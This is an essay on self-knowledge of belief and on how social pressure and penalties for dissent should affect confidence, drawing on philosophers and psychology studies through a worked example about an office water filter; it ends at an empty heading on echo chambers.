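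The rule can still seem strange, because rain is not evidence of what anyone thinks. Matthew Boyle has called the inference "mad", according to *Looking Without to See Within* on the Blog of the APA. Richard Moran avoids the problem by arguing that a person settles what she believes by making up her mind. The post compares two ways of wondering what you will have for dinner. In a restaurant you decide, but at a friend's house you have to find out what the host is cooking. Moran thinks a rational person who asks what she believes is like the restaurant diner, because she weighs the reasons and her conclusion is what she believes.

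### A new judgement or an old belief

Gertler objects that the method may create a judgement rather than reveal an existing belief. If Nora had no opinion about the weather before someone asked, looking out of the window gives her one, but it doesn't show that she already believed it was raining. Gertler compares this with finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. If you succeed, you will be right to conclude that they are wiggling, but you won't have learned whether they were wiggling before you tried.

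One repair is to use only the evidence you already had. Most people have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they can say at once that there aren't, and their answer probably reflects what they already believed. Gertler accepts this, but says that someone who limits herself to what is already in her mind is no longer just looking at the world. As a comparison, she imagines a diner whose companion asks if she can see in a mirror who is sitting behind her. If the diner turns round, she will find out who it is, but not whether she could have recognised them in the mirror.

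The repair doesn't help with beliefs that persist despite the evidence against them. Gertler's example is Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now thinks this is superstition, and if he considers the evidence, he will say he believes spilling salt is harmless. Yet whenever he spills some, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. Gertler argues that he still believes it is unlucky, whatever else he believes. He could discover this by picturing the salt falling and noticing how he feels.

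Thinking about a question can also change the belief a person is trying to identify. In Gertler's example, Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks about their future, she thinks of how little he earns from the piano and says she doubts they will marry. Her reasons for expecting to marry him are stronger overall, but harder to put into words. Gertler bases the example on research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, who argued that people explaining their feelings about a partner tend to give reasons that are easy to state. Their feelings then often shift to match those reasons.

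Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, doubts Moran's assumption that what a person concludes determines what she believes. Christopher Peacocke describes someone who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, while her hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. Her judgement, as Cassam puts it, has failed to stick. This can happen because a judgement is a momentary act, whereas a belief is a lasting state. Cassam concludes that a judgement is evidence of a belief, and usually good evidence, but doesn't guarantee that the person holds it.

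### What pressure does to the method

That evidence is weaker the more often people would make the same judgement without having the belief. Suppose people who already believe a claim judge it true 95 per cent of the time, and people who don't believe it do so 5 per cent of the time. If Nora starts out thinking it equally likely that she does or doesn't believe the claim, and then finds herself judging it true, she can be 95 per cent confident that she already believed it. Now suppose she is among colleagues who expect a yes, which raises the 5 per cent to 60. She should then be only 61 per cent confident, although the judgement may feel just as sincere.

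But the transparency method requires her to consider whether the filter works, which is the question her colleagues care about. The arguments they like may come to mind first, much as Schroeder's earnings did for Lucy. If pressure biases her answer about the filter, her answer about what she believes will have the same bias.

This doesn't always make her wrong about herself. If the pressure changed her standing belief months ago, she does believe in the filter, and the method gives the right answer. It misleads her if the pressure affects what she concludes in the meeting but not what she relies on at home. Because she will have been thinking about lead rather than lunch, the method won't reveal the pressure in either case.

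Moran could reply that Nora should stop treating her belief as a fact to discover, and decide what the evidence supports. That is good advice if a customer is waiting for an answer. But if she wants to know whether she trusted the filter when she recommended it to her sister last year, she can't find out by making a decision today. A post on the Blog of the APA similarly argues that the method can find beliefs understood as commitments, but not beliefs understood as dispositions.

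### When people can trust their own reports

In *Knowing Your Own Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2011) says he thinks that to believe something is to have a wide variety of dispositions to act, feel and reason in certain ways. One of these is the disposition to say that you believe it, so Nora's reports about herself are some evidence of what she believes. They tend to match her other dispositions if the belief is normatively neutral (it doesn't matter to anyone's standards whether she holds it), has a straightforward connection with behaviour, and shows itself mainly in explicit assertions or judgements. When these conditions aren't met, he expects that what people sincerely say will often differ from their other dispositions.

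Nora believes the printer paper is on the second floor. She goes there when she needs paper, and she says so when a new colleague asks. Nobody thinks better or worse of her for believing it.

She has two motives for finding that she believes in the filter. Her colleagues approve of people who believe in it, and she might think badly of herself if she worked for a firm that sold families a filter she distrusted.

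Nora can see the connection between her belief and her behaviour fairly easily, because she can notice what she drinks. This is much harder for Susan, whose friends want her to dismiss climate change, because changing her mind would change little in her ordinary week. Joshi thought a belief was more likely to be socially adaptive if being wrong did the believer almost no harm. Such beliefs often make little difference to what a person does, so the opinions people are most likely to hold for social reasons may also be the hardest to check against their behaviour.

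Susan's opinion seems to meet the condition about assertion, since it appears mostly in what she says. Perhaps she can't be far wrong in calling it her belief, because the belief would consist of little else. But what she says is exactly what her friends reward, so it is poor evidence of what she would think without them. Nora's belief, by contrast, should show in her behavior at the tap as well as in meetings.

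Schwitzgebel adds that people can be unsure even of what they are judging at the moment, if they are attracted to "half-empty forms of words" or not entirely persuaded by what they are saying. If everyone in the office says the filter gives families peace of mind, Nora may sincerely agree without having judged anything about lead.

### Between believing and not believing

There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Nora believes in the filter. Schwitzgebel argues that a person can be in between believing and not believing, and one of his examples is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is bright.

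Schwitzgebel compares Nora with a computer that is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. Someone who wants to play games on a plane can call it stable, but someone who needs to print a dissertation shouldn't. A careful description would include when it crashes. In the same way, a manager who wants to know what Nora will tell customers can say she believes in the filter, but Nora's babysitter would do better to assume she doesn't.

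Many philosophers would reply that a sincere judgement settles what a person believes. Marley-Payne calls this view intellectualism and argues against it in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler defend versions of it. Gendler says beliefs change in response to evidence, whereas reactions like Juliet's change only with habit. She calls the state behind such reactions an "alief". On this view, Nora believes in the filter, and buying bottled water is just a nervous habit.

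Intellectualism fits some cases well. Ben, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, reads that a bridge is closed and drives towards it the next morning anyway. It would be odd to argue with him, since he only needs reminding. But Schwitzgebel replies that habits and automatic reactions do respond to evidence. When he learned that "LOL" meant "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love", his spontaneous response to it changed too. Sincere judgements often don't respond to evidence, though. He suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their judgement about race and intelligence if good evidence against it began to appear.

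That last point is especially awkward for intellectualists when a group demands the judgement. If beliefs are states that respond to evidence, there is little reason to count a judgement as a belief when it depends on who is in the room. Suppose Nora began buying bottled water the week her two colleagues asked for the full results. She would then have responded to a possible warning sign when shopping but ignored it in meetings.

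Gertler would allow that Nora has two contradictory beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks saying this only invites confusion until someone explains in which respects she acts on each, and adds nothing useful after that. He seems right. Nora will learn more by finding out when she relies on the filter than by choosing between theories of belief.

### Defending an answer you never gave

People can be wrong about their opinions even a few minutes after stating them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg showed this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). According to Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*, 160 volunteers rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a two-page form attached to a clipboard. When they turned the first page over, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a layer of statements and exposed another set underneath.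 Two of the new statements meant the opposite of the originals, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted", for example, but the volunteers' original ratings remained on the page.

The researchers then asked the volunteers to read some statements aloud and discuss their answers. Sixty-nine per cent failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched answer "choice blindness".

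*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts. In the first experiment, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political statements on a 100-millimetre scale. The software secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over those two and two others with them. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 51.6 per cent of the altered ones.

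Participants then rated the same issues again on paper. Their ratings of the altered issues moved about 13 millimetres further towards the false answers than their ratings of the unaltered issues. A week later the difference was between 4 and 5 millimetres. This average includes the answers that people had corrected. Where they had accepted a false answer, 41 per cent of their ratings were still on the opposite side of the scale after a week, compared with 12 per cent for unaltered issues. Strandberg and colleagues found similar results in a second experiment with 232 people.

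In both experiments, people who accepted a false answer shifted further if the experimenter had also asked them to explain it. That resembles what happened to Lucy, but the evidence from the first experiment is weaker than it looks. Participants who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, so those who accepted them may have been unusually easy to sway. The difference in shift between participants who explained and those who only confirmed was small enough to be due to chance when corrected and accepted answers were counted together.

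None of these experiments tested group pressure. The participants received false information about their own answers, and no group wanted them to hold either view. Some may have gone along with the experimenter, but Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found little sign of this. They gave 118 people a questionnaire on how much they valued consistency, a trait that earlier research had linked to changing one's attitudes under social pressure. Only the extremity of the original opinion, not the questionnaire score, predicted who would correct the altered answers.

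The experiments show that people rely partly on outside records to tell what they think, and that a false record can change their opinion. They don't show that colleagues could do the same by telling Nora that she has always been enthusiastic about the filter. If colleagues did change her opinion this way, she might still feel less sure of it, which would be a clue that it wasn't originally hers. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident in the altered answers even when they had not noticed the change. Unlike an earlier Swedish study, theirs found no effect on how people intended to vote.

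### Arguing for what you don't believe

Groups often ask members to defend a view, and psychologists have long thought that doing so can change what the speaker believes. In induced-compliance experiments, researchers get people to argue for something they oppose. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will be uncomfortable about what they argued and will change their attitude to match it. People who had no choice can blame the experimenter, so they should change less.

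*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising tuition fees. Some students were reminded that they were free to refuse, while others were just given instructions. A third group wrote about a neutral topic. On a scale from 1 to 9, support for the unpopular policy afterwards averaged 2.60 among those reminded of their freedom, 2.66 among those just given instructions, and 2.14 in the neutral group.

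Freedom to refuse therefore made no detectable difference, but writing the arguments did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The 1983 study they were following had found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten people in each condition. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, most with fewer than 25 people per condition. Critics objected that students in the low-choice condition had still felt moderately free. Sleegers and colleagues answer that low-choice participants in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and researchers had still interpreted those results as support for the theory.

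The replication offers mixed support for Joshi's suggestion that dissonance helps turn pretence into belief. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than those with a neutral topic. But among the students reminded that they could refuse, those who felt worse tended to support the policy less, so discomfort doesn't seem to explain the change. They may instead have found some of their own arguments persuasive. If so, writing a brochure for the filter might shift Nora's opinion a little, even if her manager ordered her to write it. But the students' opinions shifted only slightly, and most of them still opposed the policy.

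In another kind of experiment, participants read an ambiguous description of a person and then describe him to someone who likes or dislikes him. They tend to match the listener's attitude, and later their own memories and impressions lean the same way. Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) report that in a 1978 experiment by Higgins and Rholes the effect disappeared if people expected to send a message but never produced it, which suggests that knowing the listener's attitude is not enough to cause the effect.

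Other researchers have since found the effect. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021) found it when the audience was a group that speakers saw as a unit and whose judgement they trusted. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) found it in both online and face-to-face communication. Neither was a coordinated replication on the scale of the 39-laboratory one, and an impression of a stranger is probably easier to change than an opinion someone has held for years. But if the effect applies to Nora, it could alter what she remembers of the laboratory summary, which is most of her evidence about lead.

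### Paying for accurate answers

People also say things in surveys that they may not believe. Political scientists call an answer expressive if a person gives it to show support for a side, as fans do when they say their team is the best in the world. For example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the American budget deficit rose under President Clinton, when it fell. In 2015 John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber reported that small payments for correct answers, and for answering "don't know", sharply reduced such differences between the parties.

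Some people had probably been cheering for their party, and their paid answers would reveal what they believed all along, as Kuran might expect of people who had been hiding their private opinions. Others may never have thought about the deficit until they were offered money, and the payment led them to form a judgement, as the window did for Nora. Still others may have guessed which answer the researchers would count as correct.

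Suppose 60 per cent of a party's supporters give the party's answer when they aren't paid and 40 per cent give it when they are. The payment changed the answers of at least 20 in every 100, but it doesn't show which of them had been insincere. The other 40 may not be sincere, since the payment, like the franc in Bern, may have been too small to change their answers. Payment is therefore more useful for showing that unpaid answers were unreliable than for finding out what a particular person believes.

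### Nora checks for herself

Nora could start by answering in private. Before the next meeting, she writes down the date and how sure she is, from 0 to 100, that the filter removes lead. She should write the number before any reasons, because listing reasons might change it. After the meeting she does the same again. If the first number is 70 and the second is 95, and nobody presented any new evidence, the meeting has affected her answer. The dated note also saves her from relying on her memory of what she thought. Even alone, though, she may imagine her colleagues reading the note, or be influenced by a husband who thinks the filter is a waste of money.

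A bet would give her a reason to be accurate. Suppose a friend lets her choose between winning $100 if an independent laboratory finds that the filter removes lead and winning $100 if she draws a winning ticket from a box in which 80 of the 100 tickets win. If she prefers the box, she is probably less than 80 per cent confident in the filter. She can then change the number of winning tickets until she has no preference. This works better than asking how much she would stake, because someone who dislikes risk might refuse to stake anything on a claim she believes. However, if the bet is only imaginary, she may choose the filter out of loyalty. She may also form a new opinion if she thinks hard about the choice.

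Her behaviour seems to be more solid evidence, but she might buy bottled water for the baby even if she largely trusts the filter. Suppose the bottles cost her $250 a year, and she would pay $10,000 to spare the baby a year of drinking water with lead in it. Buying them is worthwhile if there is more than a 2.5 per cent chance that the filter doesn't work, so she could have good reason to buy them even if she were 95 per cent confident in it. What she drinks herself is better evidence of whether she trusts the filter at ordinary stakes, unless she uses it at work because people are watching, or at home because it is nearest.

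She could also notice whether she feels relieved when an engineer mentions another good test result, or takes it as routine. Relief would suggest that she had not been taking the filter for granted. She might also try Gertler's exercise and picture herself filling the baby's bottle with filtered water. If she feels dread, though, it may have nothing to do with this filter. Cassam discusses an air passenger who can't help thinking that the plane will crash, although he knows there is no real evidence for it. To check, Nora could picture the same scene with another firm's filter that she has no reason to doubt. If she feels just as uneasy, the feeling is probably about babies and lead in general.

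Finally, she could imagine that her colleagues had reversed their view and now expected her to say that the filter doesn't work. This is meant to show what her belief depends on, which the other checks can't do. But if the engineers changed their minds, they would probably have a reason, and anyone who trusted them should become less confident. She therefore has to imagine a reversal unrelated to the tests, such as her colleagues going along with a new owner who wants to sell a rival filter. Even then, she is only predicting how she would react, and people who value independence, as nearly all of Asch's students did, may underestimate how much the pressure would affect them.

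Suppose Nora writes 70 when she is alone and prefers the box once it has more than 72 winning tickets. She drinks filtered water at home without thinking about it, but is relieved when test results are good. When she imagines the new owner, she finds she would no longer care to defend the filter, but would still drink from it. These results fit together fairly well. She leans towards thinking that the filter works, but has been speaking in meetings as if she were sure.

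## Deciding how far to withhold belief

Nora's notes and imaginary bets suggest that she is about 70 per cent confident in the filter, but they don't show whether that confidence is justified. Two colleagues lost their places at lunch after asking for the full results, and she suspects that others have kept quiet since. She could stay as confident as she is, lower her confidence a little, or withhold belief altogether.

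### Withholding because of the evidence and because of friends

A person's reasons to withhold belief may be epistemic or practical. Epistemic reasons concern what her evidence supports, and practical reasons concern what would happen to her or others if she held the belief. Joshi illustrates the difference with Blaise Pascal's argument that people can have good reason to believe in God even if the evidence doesn't call for it.

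Suppose Victor, one of the two colleagues who now eat alone, gets the full results, and they make it 95 per cent likely that the filter leaves lead in the water. If he believed that it does, he would struggle to hide his belief and would go on eating alone. If he withheld belief, he could sincerely call the question open, and the others might invite him back. Withholding belief would serve him best if lunch were all that mattered, but it would be an irrational response to his evidence, which would still support 95 per cent.

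Victor would also find it hard to withhold belief. People can't do that at will any more than they can believe at will, so he would have to do it indirectly, perhaps by dwelling on mistakes the laboratory might have made. He also has practical reasons besides lunch to consider, because families will drink the water, and once he counts them, even the practical case for withholding belief looks weak.

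Practical reasons have a clearer role in deciding when to look for evidence. Nora can put off reading the full results until after a deadline, or insist on seeing them before she recommends the filter to someone with a baby. Neither choice changes what her current evidence supports.

Withholding belief isn't always socially safe. Joshi points out that some groups also punish members who say they are agnostic. In Nora's office, pressure gives her a practical reason to believe in the filter and an epistemic reason to doubt it. She can use this conflict to check her motives. If she worries that colleagues are hiding evidence, she should become less sure of the claim they reward. If she instead becomes less sure of the claim they punish, she is probably responding to the penalty.

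### Keeping quiet

Nora can withhold belief and still speak up, or believe something firmly and say nothing. Withholding belief changes only her own view, whereas silence deprives other people of evidence. Each engineer at the dam kept his one worry to himself because he thought the dam would hold anyway and mentioning the worry would only annoy people.

Joshi finds the same reasoning in politics. In one example, Alice, Bob and Claire belong to the same political group. Alice has strong evidence against its position on crime, Bob against its position on the minimum wage, and Claire against its position on abortion. Each agrees with the group about everything else, so each expects to lose friends and help the other side by speaking up. If all three spoke, the group might find that it was wrong on all three subjects.

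Joshi concludes that people often have a duty to share their evidence despite social pressure, provided the burden isn't too great. The duty is imperfect, meaning that people can choose when to speak up. But someone who never does is a free rider, like a housemate who never washes the dishes. He says private humility is not a substitute, because it could not have prevented a disaster like Chernobyl, whereas people sharing what they knew might have.

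This argument supports sharing evidence more than announcing opinions. Nora can tell the meeting that she has seen only one page of results, whatever she thinks of the filter. Joshi himself sees little value in a pure contrarian. Someone who would object to any claim, true or false, provides no information by objecting.

### How much a suspicion should count

Nora doesn't know that anyone is hiding a bad result, but Joshi argues that merely being unsure whether your evidence is representative is a reason to be less confident. In the marble example, your confidence fell from 92 to about 67 per cent when there was an even chance that the red marbles were heavy enough to be a third as likely to surface. A weaker suspicion would also have lowered it.

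| Chance you gave beforehand to the red marbles being heavy | Confidence that the jar is mostly blue after the draw |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 60% |

Raising your suspicion from zero to 10 per cent lowers your confidence by nine points, more than raising it from 50 per cent to certainty does. This is because a lopsided draw is evidence that the red marbles are sinking. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance of that beforehand, drawing eight blues and two reds should raise your estimate to about 29 per cent.

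The result depends on the two possible jars being fairly evenly mixed, at 60 to 40. If one were 80 per cent blue and the other 80 per cent red, an even chance that the red marbles are heavy would lower your confidence only from almost 100 per cent to 96. So a penalty for dissent should lower your confidence most on questions where you would expect a free discussion to turn up plenty of evidence on both sides, and only slightly where you would expect the evidence to be overwhelming.

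There is no formula for how confident a person must be to believe something rather than withhold belief. As a matter of common sense, withholding seems reasonable at 67 per cent confidence and would be odd at 96 per cent. Between those levels, it's often more useful to say how confident you are.

### Misreading the group

Nora may also be wrong about her colleagues. Perhaps they are as doubtful as she is, or the two who eat alone fell out with the others over something else. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when members of a group share a mistaken idea of what the others think or do.

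The best-known example is drinking at American universities. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a 1993 study in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. On average, students rated themselves less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, almost two-thirds of students said getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose a more permissive statement for themselves, but over 60 per cent chose one to describe the general attitude on campus.

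Some students may have exaggerated how responsible they were. But Prentice and Miller found that male students' own attitudes moved over time towards what they wrongly took to be the average. A group can therefore change its members' beliefs by seeming to hold a view that few of them hold.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether telling people about this misperception helps. They randomly assigned new Princeton students to discuss either the misperception or how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, about 140 of them reported how much they drank. Those who had discussed the misperception averaged 3.1 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Estimates of the average student's comfort with drinking had fallen about equally in both groups. Schroeder and Prentice therefore think that discussing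 the misperception made students feel less bound by the norm, rather than changing what they thought the norm was.

Pluralistic ignorance often arises because the members of a group who speak most are not typical. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), Miller describes a study at Vassar College in which students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The researcher attributed this to a vocal minority of very liberal students and staff. If one engineer praises the filter at every meeting, Nora may likewise assume that everyone shares his enthusiasm.

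People can also misjudge a group's views when everyone in it speaks honestly. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) built a mathematical model in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* in which private attitudes can change faster than beliefs about other people's attitudes. As a much simpler example, suppose support for the filter drops from 90 to 50 per cent of the office, and everyone says openly what they think. If each person closes a tenth of the gap between their estimate and the true figure every week, they will still put support at 76 per cent after four weeks.

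### Imagined penalties

People misjudge the penalties for changing their views as well as the opinions of others. Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change*, asked some American partisans how a fellow party member would treat them if they adopted the other party's view on abortion, immigration or guns. They asked others how they would treat such a person. Across ten studies with 4,535 people, expected rejection exceeded actual rejection by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If both sets of ratings followed a bell curve with the same spread, the average prediction would be harsher than about 81 per cent of the reactions.

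*Unraveling a "Cancel Culture" Dynamic* (Dias, Druckman and Levendusky, 2025) found something similar in a 2021 survey. Only a minority of Americans said they had ever punished offensive speech in any of six ways, such as complaining to the speaker's employer. Respondents thought other people did this much more often.

An engineer keeps quiet because of the penalty he expects, even if nobody would impose it. In a pilot study of 131 people who had moved away from their party's view on some issue, Spelman and colleagues found that those who expected harsher reactions were somewhat more likely to censor themselves. An imaginary penalty can therefore skew Nora's evidence as much as a real one, provided the people who have the evidence believe in it. If only Nora fears the reaction at the lunch table, her evidence may be representative.

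These findings also have limits. Most participants in Spelman et al.'s studies were reacting to strangers or people they barely knew, while Nora's colleagues see each other every day. Some misperceptions may also be ordinary errors in estimating proportions. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports five experiments with 5,081 people, who underestimated how many others broadly supported climate action but overestimated how many did rare and costly things, such as donating money. If people generally overestimate how common rare things are, they may overestimate punishment for the same reason.

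Learning what a group really thinks does not reliably make people willing to speak. Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that people in 11 countries underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by between 7.5 per cent in Indonesia and 20.8 per cent in Brazil. Telling them the real figures changed little, though it made them slightly more willing to express their views.

### Whether pressure can filter out falsehood

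Many of the arguments that people discourage are bad. If listeners are easily misled, social pressure might improve their evidence by keeping out falsehoods. Joshi answers this objection by imagining three people. Arturo has no settled opinion about some claim. Benazir has evidence that she thinks supports it. Carol firmly believes the claim is false, and she can punish Benazir for sharing her evidence with Arturo.

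Joshi argues that Carol is badly placed to decide what Arturo should hear. People tend to examine arguments against their own views more strictly than arguments for them, so she will probably underrate Benazir's evidence. Arturo has no side to defend and is likely to judge it better. Even if Carol is unbiased, she doesn't know what else Arturo knows, and Benazir's evidence may justify a conclusion for him that it would not justify for her.

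Suppose Carol's evidence counts against the claim by 9 to 1, and Benazir's favours it by 3 to 1. If Arturo is undecided because he knows nothing about the subject, hearing only Benazir will make him 75 per cent confident in the claim. Carol's and Benazir's evidence together supports only 25 per cent confidence, so Carol is right that he would be misled. But Arturo may be undecided because he already has Carol's evidence, along with some of his own that favours the claim by 9 to 1. Benazir's evidence should then make him 75 per cent confident, and Carol lacks the additional evidence he started with.

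Carol doesn't need to find out which of these is true. She can tell Arturo what she knows and let Benazir do the same. His confidence should then end at 25 per cent if he started with nothing, and at 75 per cent if he already knew more than she did. Silencing Benazir is worse than answering her, as long as Arturo can follow both of them.

Joshi must also assume that social pressure does not usually favour the truth, and that people are better at judging evidence than at predicting which pressures will do good in the long run. For the first assumption, he cites Mill, who thought history was full of truths that persecution had suppressed. But Mill's examples may be a biased sample, because people remember suppressed ideas that proved right, such as Galileo's, and have forgotten many that were wrong. For the second, Joshi cites research suggesting that people are warier of being misled than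 psychologists once supposed. If our ancestors had believed everything they heard, others would have exploited them. But someone who is good at spotting a dishonest salesman may still be unable to judge a medical study.

### When experts have already weighed the evidence

Joshi accepts an exception for this kind of case. In an example he takes from Begby, a study reports that a vaccine is associated with autism. An expert knows that the study was small and that careful analyses combining many studies have not established a link. She can warn people not to be misled by it without going through the statistics. Suppose someone who has heard her warning keeps sharing the study with people who haven't. Joshi thinks social pressure on him to stop may well be beneficial.

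The exception applies only if the experts' own evidence is representative, which is unlikely if they lose jobs or friends for dissenting. Credentials don't guarantee representative evidence. The three engineers at the dam all had the right training, but each had only part of the evidence.

It can also be hard to say who the experts are. Some questions involve several fields, and an expert in one may be unable to judge an objection from another. Joshi gives the example of a city's water quality, where the people who run the treatment plant may need to hear from residents about what comes out of their taps. If Nora's engineers dismiss a customer who complains that the water tastes of metal, they can't claim to have already allowed for what the customer noticed.

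### What to ask about a penalty

The most important question is whether people are punished for their conclusions, like the economists in Joshi's Utopia, or for the quality of their work. Real cases are less clear than Utopia, because good journals also reject bad arguments, and authors may think they were punished for their conclusions when their work was only careless. A fair test would compare how two equally careful, or equally careless, studies with opposite conclusions were treated.

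Selective criticism can also be a penalty. Joshi quotes the economist Glenn Loury, who observed in 1994 that if researchers examine unpopular results more strictly than popular ones, they will tend to find what they are looking for. This can happen even if every criticism is sound. If Nora's engineers check the equipment three times after a bad test and never after a good one, they will discard more of the bad results without lying.

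Dias and colleagues found that people mostly punished statements that offended their principles, even when the speaker belonged to their own party. That makes the punishment less like a partisan attack, but it is still a problem for someone who wants representative evidence, because penalizing people for what they say keeps some conclusions hidden.

Joshi also suggests asking whether the community is emotionally invested in the answer. Few people care how fast a species of bacteria reproduces, but many care a great deal about the causes of social problems. He considers metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, a healthy field, because philosophers have reached the top of the profession while defending very different positions. Emotional investment is only a warning sign, though. Cancer researchers presumably care whether a treatment works, and that can make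 them more careful.

Finally, Nora can look for independent evidence that her sample is fair. A rival manufacturer would be glad to publish a bad result about her firm's filter, so if rivals have tested it and reported nothing wrong, she can learn much more from their silence than from her colleagues'. Results from a laboratory that earns the same fee whatever it finds would be better still.

### Morals and politics

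Moral and political questions tend to do badly on all these points. They arouse strong feelings, people often lose friends over the conclusions they reach, and few sources are independent of both sides. Joshi accepts that we should therefore usually be less confident about such questions than about chemistry or cell biology. A critic may worry that this leaves us withholding belief about nearly everything that matters.

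Joshi replies that his argument is more limited than traditional scepticism. A sceptic in the style of Descartes points out that we have no independent proof that our senses are reliable, which would count equally against every belief about the world. Joshi instead requires positive evidence that something has gone wrong, so the mere possibility of hidden evidence isn't enough. He cites the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken.

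This stops the doubt from spreading to everything, but it could still cover much of politics. The marbles also suggest that how far a penalty should lower confidence depends on how mixed the evidence would be without it. Someone who defended slavery today would certainly lose friends, but the reasons against slavery are strong and easy to find, so the penalty should hardly affect anyone's confidence that slavery is wrong. The evidence on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment is more mixed, so a person who knows that economists in her circle avoid one answer has much better grounds for withholding belief.

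People who withhold belief still have to decide what to do. A voter who is 60 per cent confident in a policy can still vote for it. She has less reason than a voter who is certain to shun people who vote the other way, and if enough people followed her example, there would be less pressure to distort the evidence.

### Saying that dissenters are silenced

The leader of an echo chamber can exploit Joshi's argument by telling members that outside experts would agree with him if they dared, so members should ignore what those experts say. This is a form of evidential preemption, and it is especially effective because the leader's claim about the experts is sometimes true.

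The argument supports much less than the leader needs. Suppose a listener starts at even odds on a claim. If the experts could speak freely, their agreement would favour the claim by 9 to 1, and she should be 90 per cent confident in it. If she learns that dissenters face a penalty, she might decide that the experts' agreement favours the claim by only 2 to 1, which lowers her confidence to 67 per cent. She still has more reason to accept what the experts say than to reject it.

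Penalties for dissent can make silence worthless as evidence for a claim, but silence supports the opposite view only if people are more likely to object to a true claim than to a false one. Suppose that without a penalty, the probability that nobody objects to a claim is 0.95 if it is true and 0.50 if it is false. Hearing no objection should then raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50 to 66 per cent. If a penalty changes those probabilities to 0.99 and 0.95, silence should raise it only to 51 per cent.

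Members should also ask the same questions about their own group. "They silence dissenters" is a popular accusation against opponents, and people who doubt it may become unpopular. If the leader expels anyone who defends an outside expert, his followers have at least as much reason to distrust one another's claims as those of outsiders.

### The filter and the vaccine

Nora has good reason to withhold belief about the filter. Her colleagues seem to have punished two people simply for asking to see the evidence, the firm's income depends on the answer, and she has found no independent test. Suppose she reached 70 per cent confidence that the filter works partly because she had heard of no failure. She assumed that she would hear about a failure half the time if there had been one, and would never hear a false report, so the silence doubled her odds that the filter works. If she now thinks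 only one failure in ten would reach her, the silence should multiply those odds by only 1.11, and her confidence should fall to about 56 per cent. That is too close to even for her to believe either that the filter works or that it doesn't.

Suppose a father withholds belief about whether vaccines cause autism because he has noticed that parents lose friends for saying they do. He is right about the penalty, but the evidence doesn't come from those parents. Social pressure would be a reason to withhold belief if it kept researchers from reporting a well-supported link, and he has no particular reason to think it does.

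Suppose he started at even odds on whether there is a link, and the published research favours there being no link by 1,000 to 1 if researchers are free to report what they find. Even if he thought there was a 5 per cent chance that they had hidden so much that the research would look the same either way, he should still be about 95 per cent confident that there is no link. If he withholds belief because of this suspicion and puts off the vaccination, his child will go unprotected because of how other parents treat one another.

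## Getting out of a bubble or an echo chamber

According to Nguyen, people get out of an epistemic bubble by finding the sources they were missing and listening to them. If Nora hasn't heard of any failed tests only because nobody around her would mention one, she can pay an independent laboratory to test the filter and believe what it reports.

An echo chamber needs a different remedy from a bubble, because its members have learned to discount outside sources. Suppose Nora thinks a water filter is as likely to work as not, and a laboratory reports that it leaves lead in the water. An honest laboratory would report this 90 per cent of the time if the filter didn't work and 10 per cent of the time if it did. A bribed one would report it 90 per cent of the time either way. If Nora is sure the laboratory is honest, she should become 90 per cent confident that the filter doesn't work. If she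 thinks there is an even chance that it was bribed, she should be only 64 per cent confident.

The report should also make her trust the laboratory less, even though it can bring her closer to the truth about the filter. If she first saw a 50 per cent chance that the laboratory was honest, she should now put that chance at about 36 per cent, because a bribed laboratory was more likely to announce a failure. Nguyen concludes that outsiders have to repair members' trust before their evidence can help much.

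### The social epistemic reboot

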